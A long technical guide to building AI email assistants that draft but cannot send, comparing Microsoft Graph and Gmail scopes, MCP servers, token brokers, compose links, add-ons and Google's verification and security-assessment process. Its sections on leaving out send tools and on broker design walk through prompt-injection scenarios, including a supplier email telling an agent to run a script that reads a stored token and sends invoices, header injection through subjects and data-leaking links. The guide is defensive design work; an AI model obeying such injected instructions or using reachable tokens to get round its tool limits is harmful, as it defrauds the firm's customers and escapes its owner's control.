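Microsoft's list of permissions that users cannot grant for themselves does not include Mail.Send, and neither does Asböck's table of all 36, which gives the dates Microsoft added them. Under the default policy, an employee who cannot allow an assistant to write drafts can therefore normally allow one to send email in their name. Google's review classes have a similar effect, because they subject gmail.compose to closer checks than gmail.send.

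This policy has some logic, since Microsoft presents it as a way to control access to Exchange and Teams content, and an app with only Mail.Send cannot read any. But such an app could email the firm's customers from its real address, claim that the firm has changed banks, and cause them to lose money. The policy also gives developers a reason to prefer sending, because a reminder agent with Mail.Send may need only one click from an employee, while the same agent with drafts needs an administrator's approval. An organisation that dislikes this can write its own consent policy that excludes Mail.Send from the permissions users may approve.

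A developer who sells the assistant to other firms will also encounter publisher verification, in which Microsoft confirms who publishes an app. A verified app shows a blue badge on the consent screen. According to Nylas, verification is free and can take only minutes if the developer already meets the requirements.

Without publisher verification, many users cannot connect the app. Microsoft's *Publisher verification* explains that where an organisation has turned on risk-based step-up consent, users cannot consent to most unverified apps from outside the organisation. This restriction covers apps registered after 8 November 2020 that ask for more than sign-in and a basic profile. The consent screen warns users that the app is risky. Administrators can also require verification in their own consent policies.

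Publisher verification doesn't remove the need for an administrator to approve Mail.ReadWrite, and it doesn't limit what an app does with the mail. The warning can also persist after verification, according to Nylas' *Understanding "This App May Be Risky" Warnings Post-Publisher Verification*, which gives Mail.ReadWrite as an example of a permission that makes the warning more likely. The warning may therefore deter customers from using a draft-only assistant, even though its developer chose a permission that cannot send mail.

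### How integration platforms undo the split

Many developers use Graph through a platform that offers one interface to Gmail, Outlook and other providers, so they don't choose which Graph calls are made. If the platform saves a draft every time it sends a message, its customers need both the drafting and sending permissions, even those who only want one.

Nylas creates a message object in the mailbox before sending it, and that first step requires Mail.ReadWrite. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, Dishant described setting up an integration that would send mail but never read it, with Mail.Send as its only mail permission. Every attempt to send failed with a 403 error and the message "missing scope required to send email" until Dishant added Mail.ReadWrite. Dishant suspected that the two-step process was the reason, and Nylas confirmed it.

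A follow-up post pointed out that this requirement comes from Nylas, not Microsoft, whose sendMail call needs only Mail.Send. The post asked for a send-only option for companies whose policies forbid Mail.ReadWrite. A separate thread on the same forum, *Nylas Microsoft grant can’t send mail (403 Access is denied)*, supports the diagnosis. The poster found that calling sendMail directly worked with the same account for which Nylas returned an error.

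Nylas declined, giving several reasons. A direct send returns no message ID, which Nylas needs to track opened emails and clicked links. Without the ID, a customer also could not reliably match a send to the copy in the Sent Items folder. Nylas could not confirm which conversation the message had joined, and large attachments need a draft to upload to. These limitations matter to a sales team that tracks its emails, but they hardly matter for the firm's reminder agent, which sends short messages and doesn't track anyone. Avoiding them means that a token for sending reminders can also read and delete the firm's mail.

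Nylas' support engineer wrote that the minimum Microsoft scope for the send endpoint is Mail.ReadWrite, which could mislead a reviewer into thinking that permission alone is enough to send. It is not, according to Microsoft's reference pages, and Dishant had added Mail.ReadWrite to an app that already had Mail.Send.

The same design exposes more mail with application permissions. In *Microsoft 365 mail output plugin W2023.1*, a thread on a forum run by the software company Upland, a customer reported that a plugin for emailing documents was failing because it called the endpoint for creating messages instead of sendMail. The customer got it working by changing the read and write settings, but said their Azure developer was unhappy about it. The plugin uses application permissions, so it can read every mailbox in the company unless an administrator narrows its access in Exchange.

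A draft-only agent needs Mail.ReadWrite and should not have Mail.Send. OpenWork Labs' *Create an Outlook draft as the calling member* documents a suitable call, which uses the delegated Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft and never sends it. But a platform that offers drafting usually offers sending as well, and may request both permissions when the user first connects, so the developer should check which permissions the connection has. If they include Mail.Send, Microsoft will accept a request to send, and only the platform's own code prevents the agent from sending mail.

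## Building a Gmail agent that can only draft

Microsoft's servers can stop the assistant from sending Outlook mail, but a Gmail developer has to do it some other way, because Gmail's drafting scopes also allow sending. Four designs are practical:

- an MCP server with no send tool in its tool list
- a broker that holds the token and will only read mail and save drafts
- read-only access, plus a link that opens a prefilled reply for the owner to send
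- a Gmail add-on that acts only when the owner uses it

They differ mainly in how easily a hijacked assistant could get hold of a token that sends mail.

### Leaving out the send tool

In the simplest design, an MCP server holds the token and gives the model tools only for reading mail and creating drafts. The server usually runs on the same computer as the assistant. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices, the model has no tool for forwarding them.

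*Gmail MCP Server*, a page in Glama's online directory of MCP servers, describes an example server with only two tools, get_unread_emails and create_draft_reply. The server's code, which Glama also publishes, requests the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose scopes, so its token can still send mail.

A larger open-source server, workspace-mcp, covers Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Google services. Whoever runs it can choose one of five Gmail permission levels, each including the scopes of the levels before it. The table is based on the server's code on Glama.

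| Level | Scopes it adds | Can the token send mail? |
|---|---|---|
| readonly | gmail.readonly | No |
| organize | gmail.labels, gmail.modify | Yes |
| drafts | gmail.compose | Yes |
| send | gmail.send | Yes |
| full | gmail.settings.basic | Yes |

At the drafts level, the token holds gmail.readonly, gmail.labels, gmail.modify and gmail.compose. The token can already send mail at the organize level, though the name suggests that level only files mail, so the send level adds a scope but no new ability. Because the levels are cumulative, a developer who wants drafts must also accept gmail.modify, which lets the assistant move the real supplier's warning to the trash.

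Choosing the drafts level may not remove the send tool. The project's scope code, in Glama's *Google Workspace OAuth Scopes*, treats `gmail.modify` as covering `gmail.send`, which matches Google's rules. If the server uses the same test to decide which tools to offer, the model still gets `send_gmail_message`. A developer can check by starting the server and running `workspace-cli list`, which prints the available tools. Newer documentation, reposted as TypingMind's *Google Workspace MCP*, includes a `--disabled-tools` option for removing a tool by name.

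The server also groups its tools into three tiers. According to the project's PyPI page, *Google Workspace MCP Server*, the smallest tier, core, includes send_gmail_message but not draft_gmail_message, which comes with the extended tier. Core is therefore the wrong choice for drafting, even for a developer who picks it out of caution.

The Workspace extension for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, ties its scopes to switches that turn groups of tools on or off. Gemini CLI Extensions' *Release Notes* (2026) date this feature to version 0.0.8, released on 1 May 2026. Gmail has two groups, both on by default. The read group uses gmail.readonly, and the write group uses gmail.modify. The write group has seven tools, including send, createDraft and sendDraft.

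Turning off the whole write group removes all its tools, including createDraft, and the extension stops requesting gmail.modify when the user signs in. To keep drafting, a developer has to leave the group on and turn off the two sending tools individually, but then the token still includes gmail.modify. Gemini CLI Extensions' *Feature Configuration* gives the setting "gmail.send:off,gmail.sendDraft:off" as an example.

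The setting is easy to misread because gmail.send is the name of both a tool and a Google scope. The setting turns off only the tool, so the token keeps the same permissions. If the developer doesn't also turn off sendDraft, the model can still create a draft and then send it.

### How an agent gets around its tool list

A tool list doesn't protect the token from an agent that can run commands or read files on the same computer.

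Several servers leave the token where such an agent could find it. *Gmail MCP Server*, a different project from the two-tool server, keeps it in a token.json file in a folder belonging to the user. Under its setup instructions, the app's client ID and secret go in the AI application's configuration file. Its documentation lists sending as "permission granted but not used by this server". Apache Magpie's *tools/gmail/* describes a tool for handling security reports that only reads and drafts mail, but its preferred drafting method uses a refresh token stored in a file on the user's machine.

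Suppose the firm's assistant uses a server like these and can also run commands. The supplier's email tells it to run a script to "check the invoice format". The script reads the token file, gets a new access token from Google if the old one has expired, and calls messages.send with ten invoices attached. Google accepts the call because the token's scope allows sending. The MCP server's log doesn't record the call because it never passes through the server.

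Restricting access to the file may not help. The server in GitHub's *gmail-mcp* saves its credentials so that only the user's account can read them. This keeps out other people who use the computer, but not an assistant running under that account. The Gemini extension uses the operating system's keychain where it can. The keychain is harder to read than a file, but it still has to release the token to the server, and code running under the same account may also be able to get it.

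Glama's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP* describes a modified copy of workspace-mcp for use with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its developer removed the send tool and several others that could leak data, including one that created mail filters, which can forward incoming mail. The developer also blocked adding people to calendar events, because Google emails them an invitation. A review of a tool list should cover such indirect ways to send mail as well as tools with "send" in their names.

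The documentation contradicts itself about sending. It describes gmail.compose as "For drafts only, NOT sending" and says the server can't send email because it lacks gmail.send. It later warns that a hijacked Claude could write code that calls Google's APIs directly with the same credentials. The warning is correct because the token has gmail.compose and gmail.modify, which both allow sending. Google would block the same code from creating a forwarding filter because the token lacks gmail.settings.basic.

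An ordinary software update can also break the tool list. The code in Glama's *Tool Registry for Conditional Tool Registration* registers every tool and then deletes the unwanted ones from an internal part of FastMCP, the library the server uses. If a new version of FastMCP renamed that part, the code would skip the deletion without reporting an error, and the model would get every tool. A server that stops when it can't apply its filter would be safer.

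Leaving out the send tool is reasonable if the model can only call the listed tools and can't run code, read files or make web requests of its own. It's a poor choice for a coding agent or a general assistant on the owner's laptop. Claude Code can ask the owner before it runs a command, but the owner would have to recognise a malicious script.

### Keeping the token in a broker

A broker keeps the token out of the assistant's reach by running on another computer, or at least under an account the assistant can't use. The assistant gets a key that works only with the broker. If a malicious script steals this key, it can read whatever mail the broker allows and fill the Drafts folder, but it can't send mail.

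The two-tool server shows how a small mistake can undo this. Its sign-in component stores the Google token and gives the AI application a random string instead, as a broker should. But the component also has an address, /introspect, that returns the Google token in exchange for the string, because the server's mail component needs the token to call Gmail. The code doesn't check which program is making the request, so any program that has the string and can reach the address can get the Google token and send mail until the token expires. The developer could fix this by requiring a separate secret that only the mail component has.

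A remote MCP server isn't necessarily a broker either. In one of workspace-mcp's modes, an outside system handles sign-in and the client includes a Google access token with every tool call, so the assistant's side still holds a token that can send mail. Google's hosted Gmail server isn't a ready-made draft-only broker, because Google lists sending, replying and forwarding among its actions.

### A specification for the broker

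This broker serves the firm's assistant, which reads suppliers' emails and prepares replies. Its token holds gmail.readonly and gmail.compose. It offers four operations.

| Operation | The assistant supplies | The broker does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search terms | Calls messages.list and returns only messages labelled "Suppliers" |
| Read | A message ID | Calls messages.get, checks for the label, and returns the text and any attachments |
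| Create a reply | A message ID and plain text | Fills in the recipient, subject and thread, then calls drafts.create |
| Update a reply | A draft ID and plain text | Checks that the draft is its own and nobody has edited it, then calls drafts.update |

The owner can set up a Gmail filter to apply the "Suppliers" label. Glama's *Gmail MCP Server*, a third project with that name, has a similar restriction, but it stores the list of permitted labels in the AI application's settings. An assistant that can edit files could change the list there, so the firm's broker should store it instead.

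**Refused calls.** The broker refuses everything else, including drafts.send, messages.send, deleting drafts, changing labels and changing settings. It should build each Gmail request itself and never forward one the assistant wrote. Gmail also accepts messages sent through a separate upload address or inside a batch request, which bundles several calls, so a broker that forwarded requests and blocked only the usual send address would let those messages through. As a second check, the part of the broker that contacts Google should accept only the calls in the table.

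**Recipients.** The assistant can't choose who receives a reply. The broker addresses it to the sender of the original email and adds nobody to Cc or Bcc. If the email's reply-to address differs from the sender's, the broker leaves the To field empty, so the owner has to fill it in before sending. This guards against a forged sender address, but not against a fraudster using the supplier's hacked account.

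The broker also removes line breaks from the subject it copies. A line break in an email header can start a new header, so a specially written subject could otherwise add a Bcc recipient. The GitHub project takes the same precaution.

Replies to suppliers rarely need attachments, so the first version should refuse them. If the firm later needs them, the broker could accept files only from one folder, as the GitHub project does, so that an injected instruction can't make the assistant attach a credentials file. None of these checks would detect another supplier's prices pasted into the text, so the owner has to catch that when reading the draft.

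**Updates.** An update replaces the whole Gmail draft, and OpenWork's *Replace a Gmail draft's full content* warns that anything left out is lost. The broker therefore rebuilds the whole message each time, including recipients and headers. After each save, it also records the ID of the message inside the draft. If that ID has changed by the next update, someone has edited the draft, and the broker does not overwrite it. The owner could still edit the draft between the check and the update, so the broker should keep a copy of the text it replaces.

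If a call to Google times out, the broker can't determine whether Google saved the draft. OpenWork advises against automatically retrying a write when its outcome is uncertain. The broker should check for the draft before retrying, because a second copy might lead the owner to send the reply twice.

The broker also needs a daily limit on drafts, so that a hijacked assistant can't flood the owner's mailbox. The GitHub project allows 300 a day and 3,000 a month by default. A firm that answers thirty supplier emails a day could set its limit at fifty.

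**Logging.** For each request, the broker records the time, the operation, the message and draft IDs, the recipient, and whether it accepted the request. It also stores a hash of the draft's text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The firm can compare this with a hash of the sent message to see whether the owner changed the draft, without keeping another copy of the email. The log contains no tokens, and the assistant can't edit it. The GitHub project has a similar log that hides sensitive details, but users have to turn it on. The firm's log should always be on, and any request to send should alert the developer, because the assistant has no reason to make one.

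**Token storage.** The refresh token and the app's client secret stay in an encrypted store that only the broker can read. *Gmail Provider*, part of the documentation for the MailAtlas email library, gives similar advice and has the backend pass the library a short-lived access token. The firm's broker shouldn't pass even that to the assistant, because it could be used to send a lot of mail before it expires. The broker must also keep tokens out of its replies and error messages. If the owner suspects a theft, they should revoke the app's access in the Google account, because changing the assistant's key wouldn't disable a stolen Google token.

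Someone who takes over the broker's server can still send mail, and so can a script that finds an old Gmail token left on the assistant's computer after testing. But the firm now has one small program to protect and review, and the assistant's other software no longer affects whether mail can be sent.

### Opening a prefilled reply

A developer can give the assistant only the gmail.readonly scope, so that its token can't be used to send mail. The assistant reads the supplier's email and writes a reply, and the app turns the reply into a link. When the owner clicks the link, a new message opens with the recipient, subject and text filled in. The owner checks the message and presses send.

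A mailto link works with most mail programs. A short one looks like this, with %20 standing for a space:

`mailto:accounts@supplier.example?subject=Bank%20details&body=Thank%20you`

The other option is a link to Gmail's own compose page, which takes the recipient, subject and text in fields called `to`, `su` and `body`. The link opens Gmail even if the owner's computer uses another program for mailto links. However, it isn't part of the Gmail API, so Google could change the format without notice.

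With either link, Google would reject the assistant's attempts to send or save a draft. Existing servers can supply the read-only part. In read-only mode, workspace-mcp requests only read-only scopes and removes the writing tools. The Gemini extension does much the same for Gmail when the write group is off. If the owner has already signed in with wider scopes, the developer should revoke the old token and have the owner sign in again.

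The links are less convenient than drafts. They carry plain text and can't reliably include attachments, and a very long reply may exceed what a browser or mail program accepts. The message also normally starts a new conversation, so a colleague who opens the supplier's original email might not see that anyone has answered it.

The app should build the link from separate fields and never display a link the model has written. A hijacked model could write a link labelled "Open reply" that, when clicked, sends invoice details to an attacker's website as part of the URL. The app also has to encode special characters in the text, or a reply containing "&bcc=" followed by an email address could add a hidden recipient.

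This design suits the firm's reminder agent particularly well because the agent works from accounting records and could produce mailto links without any access to Gmail. Someone would have to click each link and send the reminder, which is manageable for ten customers but tedious for two hundred.

The protection doesn't work if the assistant can control the owner's browser while the owner is signed in to Gmail. It could then open the link and click send without using the Gmail API.

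### Working inside an add-on

In an add-on, the developer's code calls the model each time the owner clicks to request a reply. The model needs only the text of the open email and should return only the text of the reply.

Gmail includes the add-on's temporary token in the details of the click, so code that passes all of those details to the model also gives it the token. If the model can make web requests, an injected instruction might then cause it to send mail using the token.

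The add-on compose scope also permits sending, so a bug could make the add-on send a message when the owner asked only for a draft.

An add-on could also warn about changed bank details as soon as the owner opens the email. That needs a wider scope, gmail.addons.current.message.readonly, which Google classes as sensitive and says allows access while the add-on is running.

### Choosing a design

For the firm's assistant, the choice depends mostly on whether replies have to be waiting in the right conversation when the owner arrives in the morning. If so, the developer should build the broker. If the owner is happy to ask for each reply, an add-on gives the assistant much less access to the mailbox. A compose link is best if the firm wants Google to block sending through the API and can do without saved drafts.

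| Design | What the model can reach | Where the token is | What prevents sending | What would break it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No send tool | The listed mail tools, plus anything its other tools can reach | In the MCP server, often on the assistant's computer | The server's tool list | Code that reads the token, or a filter that fails | The model can't run code or read files, and the firm trusts the server |
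| Broker | Permitted mail and its own reply drafts | On a separate server or account | The broker's code | A takeover of the broker, or another Gmail token within the assistant's reach | Drafts must be ready while the owner is away |
| Read-only access and a compose link | All mail, unless the app limits it | In the app, with gmail.readonly only | Google's servers | An older, wider token, or control of the owner's browser | The owner can open and send each reply, and separate conversations are acceptable |
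| Gmail add-on | The open email, if the developer passes on nothing else | In the add-on's code, temporarily | The add-on's code, with Google limiting when it can act | A bug or malicious code that sends during a click | The owner wants help with one email at a time |

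## Passing Google's verification and security assessment

The firm can use any of these designs on its own mailbox without Google's approval. A developer who wants to sell the assistant to other firms must first get Google to verify it. The three designs other than the add-on also need a yearly security assessment by an outside company, because they use what Google calls restricted scopes.

Google has three kinds of review. The expected times in the table come from Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says they are not guaranteed and depend partly on how quickly the developer responds.

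| Review | What Google checks | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Brand verification | The app's name, logo, web addresses and domain are genuine | 2–3 business days |
| Sensitive scope verification | The app has an approved use, isn't deceptive and asks for the minimum | 10 business days |
| Restricted scope verification | The app doesn't misuse the data, and an assessor confirms that it handles data securely | 6 weeks |

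### Who can skip verification

If the firm has an account with Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations, it can register the assistant as an internal app. The firm's organisation must own the Google Cloud project, which holds the app's registration and settings. Google says the app's users then see no warning and there is no limit on their number. Nobody outside the organisation can use the app.

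An owner with an ordinary Gmail account can rely on the personal-use exemption. It covers apps with fewer than 100 users, whom Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes as people the developer knows personally. These users must click through a warning that Google hasn't verified the app. Apps still in testing are also exempt, with the same warning and user cap, but only accounts on the developer's list of testers can sign in.

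The 100-user cap lasts for the life of the project, and Google says nobody can reset it. Users who leave still count, so a developer who lets 35 firms try the assistant, with three users each, will reach the cap before everyone at the last two firms has signed in. Google then disables sign-in for new users. However, when GMass, which sells a mass-emailing extension for Gmail, complained in 2019 that Google was miscounting the users of another GMass app, Google raised that app's cap to 200, according to the company's diary, *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* (2019).

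Google's guidance is inconsistent on whether an app sold only to Workspace customers needs verification. One page says an administrator can trust or install an app for the whole organisation even if Google hasn't verified it. The guide to restricted scopes says an app installed this way still needs verification if it uses sensitive or restricted scopes. A developer might find a first pilot customer through a willing administrator, but basing a business on unverified installs would be risky.

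These exemptions excuse an app from the review. Google still expects every app to follow its policy on user data.

### Why Google restricts drafting more than sending

Google classes each scope as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. It classes gmail.send as sensitive. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists eight Gmail scopes, including gmail.readonly, gmail.compose, gmail.modify and gmail.insert.

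Google's current policy classifies a Gmail scope as restricted if it lets an app "read, create, or modify message bodies (including attachments), metadata, or headers", or if it controls forwarding or access to the mailbox. The gmail.compose scope lets an app create drafts and read or modify existing ones, including those the owner wrote. By contrast, Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* says gmail.send does not let an app read or modify the mailbox.

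An app that sends an email also creates a message body, so the definition only works if Google means messages that the app can store or open in the mailbox. Even then, it doesn't explain why Google classes the add-on compose scope as non-sensitive, since that scope lets an app create drafts. The reason is presumably that the owner has to be using the add-on at the time.

The classes mostly reflect what an app could learn from the owner's mail or do to it. Like Microsoft's default consent policy, they are a poor guide to how much an app could harm other people by sending mail.

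If the firm's reminder agent sends payment reminders directly, its developer needs only sensitive scope verification. Saving the reminders as drafts for someone to check is safer, but it requires restricted scope verification and a security assessment, so it costs more and takes longer to approve.

The assistant that answers suppliers has to read their emails, and gmail.readonly is already restricted, so adding gmail.compose doesn't move it into a stricter class. Omitting gmail.compose, as the compose-link design does, doesn't avoid the assessment either. The stricter rules for drafting therefore affect only apps that write drafts without reading mail. There are probably few of these, since most apps that draft replies need to see what they are replying to.

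### Approved uses of Gmail data

Even a well-built app can fail if Google doesn't approve of its purpose. Google accepts four kinds of app:

- email programs in which people read and write mail
- automatic email backup
- tools that make email more productive
- tools that report on information in emails, such as parcel deliveries

The firm's assistant belongs with the productivity tools. Google's examples of these include customer management, delayed sending and AI summaries. Drafting replies isn't listed but is similar to these. The developer picks the app's type when submitting it, or may leave the question blank for Google's team to decide if they can't tell which type applies.

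Google refuses apps that send spam and allows bulk commercial mail only to people who agreed to receive it. The reminder agent should be acceptable, since it writes to customers about invoices they haven't paid. It would help for the developer to tie each email to an unpaid invoice, so that a reviewer can see that nobody could use the agent to advertise to strangers.

Google's Limited Use rules allow the app to use the data only for features that users can plainly see, and to pass it to another company for such a feature only with the user's consent. There are exceptions for security, legal duties and the sale of the business. The developer may not sell the data or use it for advertising.

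Two other rules might surprise the developer of an accounts assistant. Staff can't read customers' emails to check the quality of the drafts unless the customer has agreed to let them view those particular messages. The app also can't use the emails to judge anyone's creditworthiness, so a feature that rated customers by their reasons for paying late would break the policy.

### Rules for AI agents

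Google's policy bans using Workspace data to train or improve an AI model, except a model personalised for that user. Google counts a model as personalised if it runs only on the user's device or serves only one user or organisation. The developer could tune a model on a firm's past replies for that firm's own use, but couldn't pool replies from all customers to improve the assistant.

It is less clear how this applies to an assistant that sends each email to a general-purpose model on another company's servers. The policy approves AI summaries and allows data transfers for visible features, but the FAQ says at one point that apps must use Google data only for personalised models, which, read literally, would rule out many AI email products. The reading that fits both is that a hosted model may process an email to write the reply, but the company running it may not keep the email in the model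 or train on it. The developer should get that company's commitment to this in writing and name the company to users.

An app with restricted scopes must protect against prompt injection, either with Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens a model's inputs and outputs, or by other means. The policy sets no standard for how effective the protection must be. A broker that blocks sending arguably qualifies, because it limits what an injected instruction can do, but a reviewer may expect a filter as well.

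**Confirmation.** In the policy, Google tells developers to "granularly require users to confirm" an agent's use of MCP servers, tools and skills. Read strictly, this means the owner must approve every call, so an assistant could not draft replies overnight. However, the sentence is an example in a passage about asking for access when the app needs it, so it may only mean that users approve each kind of action before the agent starts using it. Google doesn't specify which it means. At a minimum, the developer could have the owner switch on "read supplier emails" and "save reply drafts" separately, and show the reviewers this step.

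Gmail doesn't enforce the confirmation rule, because it checks only the token.

### Justifying each scope

The developer has to explain what each scope is for and why a narrower one would not work. For the firm's assistant, the explanation could read:

- **gmail.readonly:** "The app reads the text and attachments of supplier emails to prepare replies. gmail.metadata would not be sufficient because it covers only labels and headers."
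- **gmail.compose:** "The app saves each reply as a draft in the original conversation, where the user edits and sends it. gmail.send would not be sufficient because it cannot create drafts."

Google may also ask why the add-on scopes wouldn't be enough. The developer can answer that the assistant works overnight.

A reviewer may still propose gmail.send, which is Google's standard suggestion for apps that request gmail.compose but don't need to manage drafts. The developer should not accept it just to get through the review, because the app could no longer create drafts for the owner to check in Gmail. Google accepts the reply "Unable to use narrower scopes" with an explanation.

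The same page recommends gmail.compose for apps that only send email and don't manage drafts. This looks like a misprint, since it contradicts the advice just above it. Those apps should use gmail.send.

Google rejects requests for scopes that an app might need later, so a developer who plans to add a send button next year can't request gmail.send now. It helps to state in the justification that the current app doesn't send mail, because requesting gmail.compose suggests that it does.

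A drafting assistant that connects through IMAP will have trouble passing Google's verification because it needs the full mail.google.com scope. Google tells developers of such apps to move to the Gmail API.

### Submitting the app and answering reviewers

The process has a fixed order:

1. The developer publishes a home page and a privacy policy on a domain they own. The home page has to describe the app and be open to anyone, and the policy has to explain how the app uses, stores and shares Google data.
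2. In Google's Cloud Console, the developer enters the app's name, logo and links, then starts brand verification. An automated check usually takes a few minutes, and the developer can ask for a manual review if it fails.
3. The developer declares every scope the app requests. These must match the scopes on the consent screen.
4. The developer uploads an unlisted YouTube video of the app in use.
5. The developer chooses the type of app, adds the justifications and submits everything.

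The video has to show a user granting access, with the consent screen in English and the app's client ID visible in the browser's address bar. It then has to show what the app does with each scope. For the firm's assistant, it could show the software reading a supplier's email and saving a reply as a draft, then the owner opening the draft in Gmail and sending it. Google's *Verification requirements* says that an app which trains a personalised model must also show the user agreeing to the training.

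In addition to having a privacy policy, the app itself must explain what data it collects and why, immediately before it asks for consent. The notice might say that the assistant reads messages labelled "Suppliers", sends their text to a named AI company to write replies, and saves the replies as drafts. The developer must also state publicly that the app follows the Limited Use rules and explain to users how to delete their data.

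Google's reviewers send their questions by email, and the process can take months. According to GMass' diary, Google first asked the company to explain its scopes on 7 February 2019. It asked for a video in March, found the first one insufficient and asked for another. On 20 April it told GMass to get a security assessment, which GMass passed in October, eight months after the first question. GMass spent some weeks of that time improving its security before the testing began.

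More recently, developers have reported not receiving the emailed instructions that start Google's security assessment. *Never Received CASA Assessment Email* describes a wait of more than two months with every other requirement resolved. *Stuck on CASA assessment requirement* (2026) describes an app that was submitted in May 2026 and passed the home page check in June. Its developer had received neither the instructions nor a reply to an email to Google's review team. That app used Google Drive, but it was stuck at the same step. Forum complaints don't show how common this is, because developers whose reviews go smoothly have little reason to post. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't promise customers a launch date based on Google's six weeks.

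It helps to add several colleagues to the project as owners or editors, because Google sends its notices to people in those roles. The developer should also keep new scopes out of the live app until Google approves them, because even a verified app shows the warning screen again if it requests an unapproved scope. If Google rejects the app, users can no longer grant it the scopes in question, and the developer has to submit everything again.

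### The security assessment

Google uses the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), a set of requirements from the App Defense Alliance, an industry group. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the assessment is the last step of a restricted review, and the developer should wait for Google's email before starting it.

The security assessment has two assurance levels, AL1 and AL2. The App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* explains that an app must meet the same requirements at both, and only the method of checking differs. At AL1, the developer supplies evidence and an authorised laboratory verifies it. At AL2, the laboratory tests the app, the servers it runs on and the places where it stores data. Google chooses the level based on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and other signs of risk.

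Many developers and some of Google's pages still use the older names, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 2 seems close to AL1, since the developer supplied most of the evidence for Tier 2 as well. Tier 3 included a review of the live servers, which is now part of AL2.

The App Defense Alliance's *CASA Authorized Assessors* listed nine companies in October 2025: Bishop Fox, KPMG, Leviathan Security, NCC Group, NetSentries Technologies, Orange Cyberdefense South Africa, Prescient Security, TAC Security and DEKRA. The developer agrees on a price directly with one of these companies, and Google takes no fee.

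Leviathan Security Group's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* lists AL1 at $3,000 for a start within 30 days, $4,500 within 10 days and $6,000 within two days. Each price includes one round of retesting, and the company lists no price for AL2. inbox.dog, a service that handles Gmail sign-in for other apps, paid TAC Security much less, about $550, according to its post *Passing Google's CASA Tier 2 Audit for Gmail OAuth*. In May 2026, a developer posting as Temple expected to pay at least $675 for each of two small apps, according to *CASA Assessment*.

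These prices are much lower than those that alarmed developers when Google introduced the assessments. The lowest 2019 figure, $15,000, is 22 times what Temple expected to pay. GMass' *My feelings on Google's $15,000-$75,000 OAuth verification process and security assessment* (2019) reports that two other companies, Context.io and EmailMonkey, had announced they would close. GMass also decided to close one of its own extensions because it could not justify the fee.

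The two prices cover different work, though. Leviathan's testers examined GMass themselves, and on the first day found a critical flaw of a kind that can let an attacker run commands on a database. inbox.dog paid mainly for an automated scan. The old figures still put people off. In *What happened to Local App Gmail API access?* (2026), loknload had read that assessments typically cost over $10,000 and called that unaffordable for a small app.

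An app has to pass verification and the security assessment again every year. Google first checks that the app still complies with the policy, and an assessor then repeats the whole assessment, even if the developer has changed nothing. Google can raise an app from AL1 to AL2 as it gains users, but an app that has passed at AL2 stays there. Adding a restricted scope can bring the next assessment forward.

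### What the assessors look for

CASA follows OWASP's general standard for application security. The scan of inbox.dog produced ten findings, one of low severity and nine informational. Most were about missing security headers (instructions a website sends to the browser) or similar settings.

inbox.dog's developers then reviewed their own code and found more serious problems that the scan had missed. An attacker could have redirected the codes that Google issues during sign-in to an address of their choosing. There was also no limit on how often someone could request tokens. For an email agent, a stolen sign-in code may lead to a token that sends mail, so the flaw the scan missed mattered more than anything it found.

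Developers also answer a questionnaire. *CASA SAQ The Exact Questions*, a list posted by the maker of a Gmail extension, includes a request for documentation of the app's components, important data flows and trust boundaries. The developer of the firm's assistant could describe the broker there. An assessor might then usefully ask who can reach the token, but a written answer doesn't prove that the broker blocks sending.

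CASA doesn't appear to test which emails an app can send. Nielsen (2024), who develops the desktop email program MailMate, published the 19 scan checks from his assessment. They cover matters such as cookies, encryption and malicious input, and none concerns what the app can send. He scanned his own code, answered most questions by ticking boxes, and described the assessment as resting completely on good faith. At AL2, a laboratory does its own testing, but the alliance's description of that level doesn't mention sending mail either.

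An assessor also has little reason to object to an app sending mail, because Google authorised it to do so by approving gmail.compose. The demonstration video does little to show that an app only drafts, because the developer chooses which features to film. A verified app with a CASA letter may handle data carefully and still send an email that its developer promised it would only draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal*, the alliance is still developing an assessment for AI applications.

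### Apps that keep mail on the user's device

An assistant that runs entirely on its owner's computer might once have been exempt from the assessment of how its developer stores data. Under Google's May 2022 policy, an app "may be exempt" if it ran on the user's device and sent restricted data elsewhere only as the user had configured.

By 2024 Google was asking such apps for assessments. That year it extended the requirement to Mimestream, a desktop mail program that keeps mail on the user's device (Neil J., *Mimestream is CASA verified*, 2024). Nielsen received a similar demand for MailMate. In March 2026 loknload reported that Google had refused to give an iPhone app access to Gmail without an assessment, and asked what had happened to the exemption.

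Google's published answers differ on whether a purely local app needs a security assessment. According to its guide to restricted scopes, an app needs one if it can access data "from or through a third-party server", which suggests that a purely local app does not. A community manager on Google's forum told the user loknload that local apps aren't automatically exempt, but that reply is weak evidence because the manager had copied it from Gemini, Google's AI model.

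The current policy has no exemption for local apps. It requires every app with restricted scopes to follow CASA, and allows Google to require an outside assessment as well, depending on the API and the number of users. Google can therefore choose not to require an outside assessment for a local app, but the developer can't insist on this and should budget for the fee. In a forum thread started by Kein, *How should an early-stage Gmail client choose OAuth flow to pass verification*, another user says that an app can pass verification if it stores no mail or tokens on its own server. That may be true, but the app could still need an outside assessment.

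Many AI assistants send email to a hosted model. When an assistant does this with a supplier's email, the email leaves the owner's computer.

### First-year cost and time

The table compares both versions of the reminder agent with the assistant that answers suppliers. It includes the add-on because that design avoids most of the process. The fees are for AL1 and exclude the developer's time.

| App | Scopes | Review | Assessment fee | Time without delays |
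|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends reminders | gmail.send | Brand and sensitive | None | About 2½ weeks |
| Saves reminders as drafts | gmail.compose | Brand and restricted | $550–$6,000 | About 6½ to 12 weeks |
| Reads suppliers' emails and drafts replies | gmail.readonly and gmail.compose | Brand and restricted | $550–$6,000 | About 6½ to 12 weeks |
| Drafts a reply when the owner clicks in Gmail | The two non-sensitive add-on scopes | Brand only | None | 2–3 business days |

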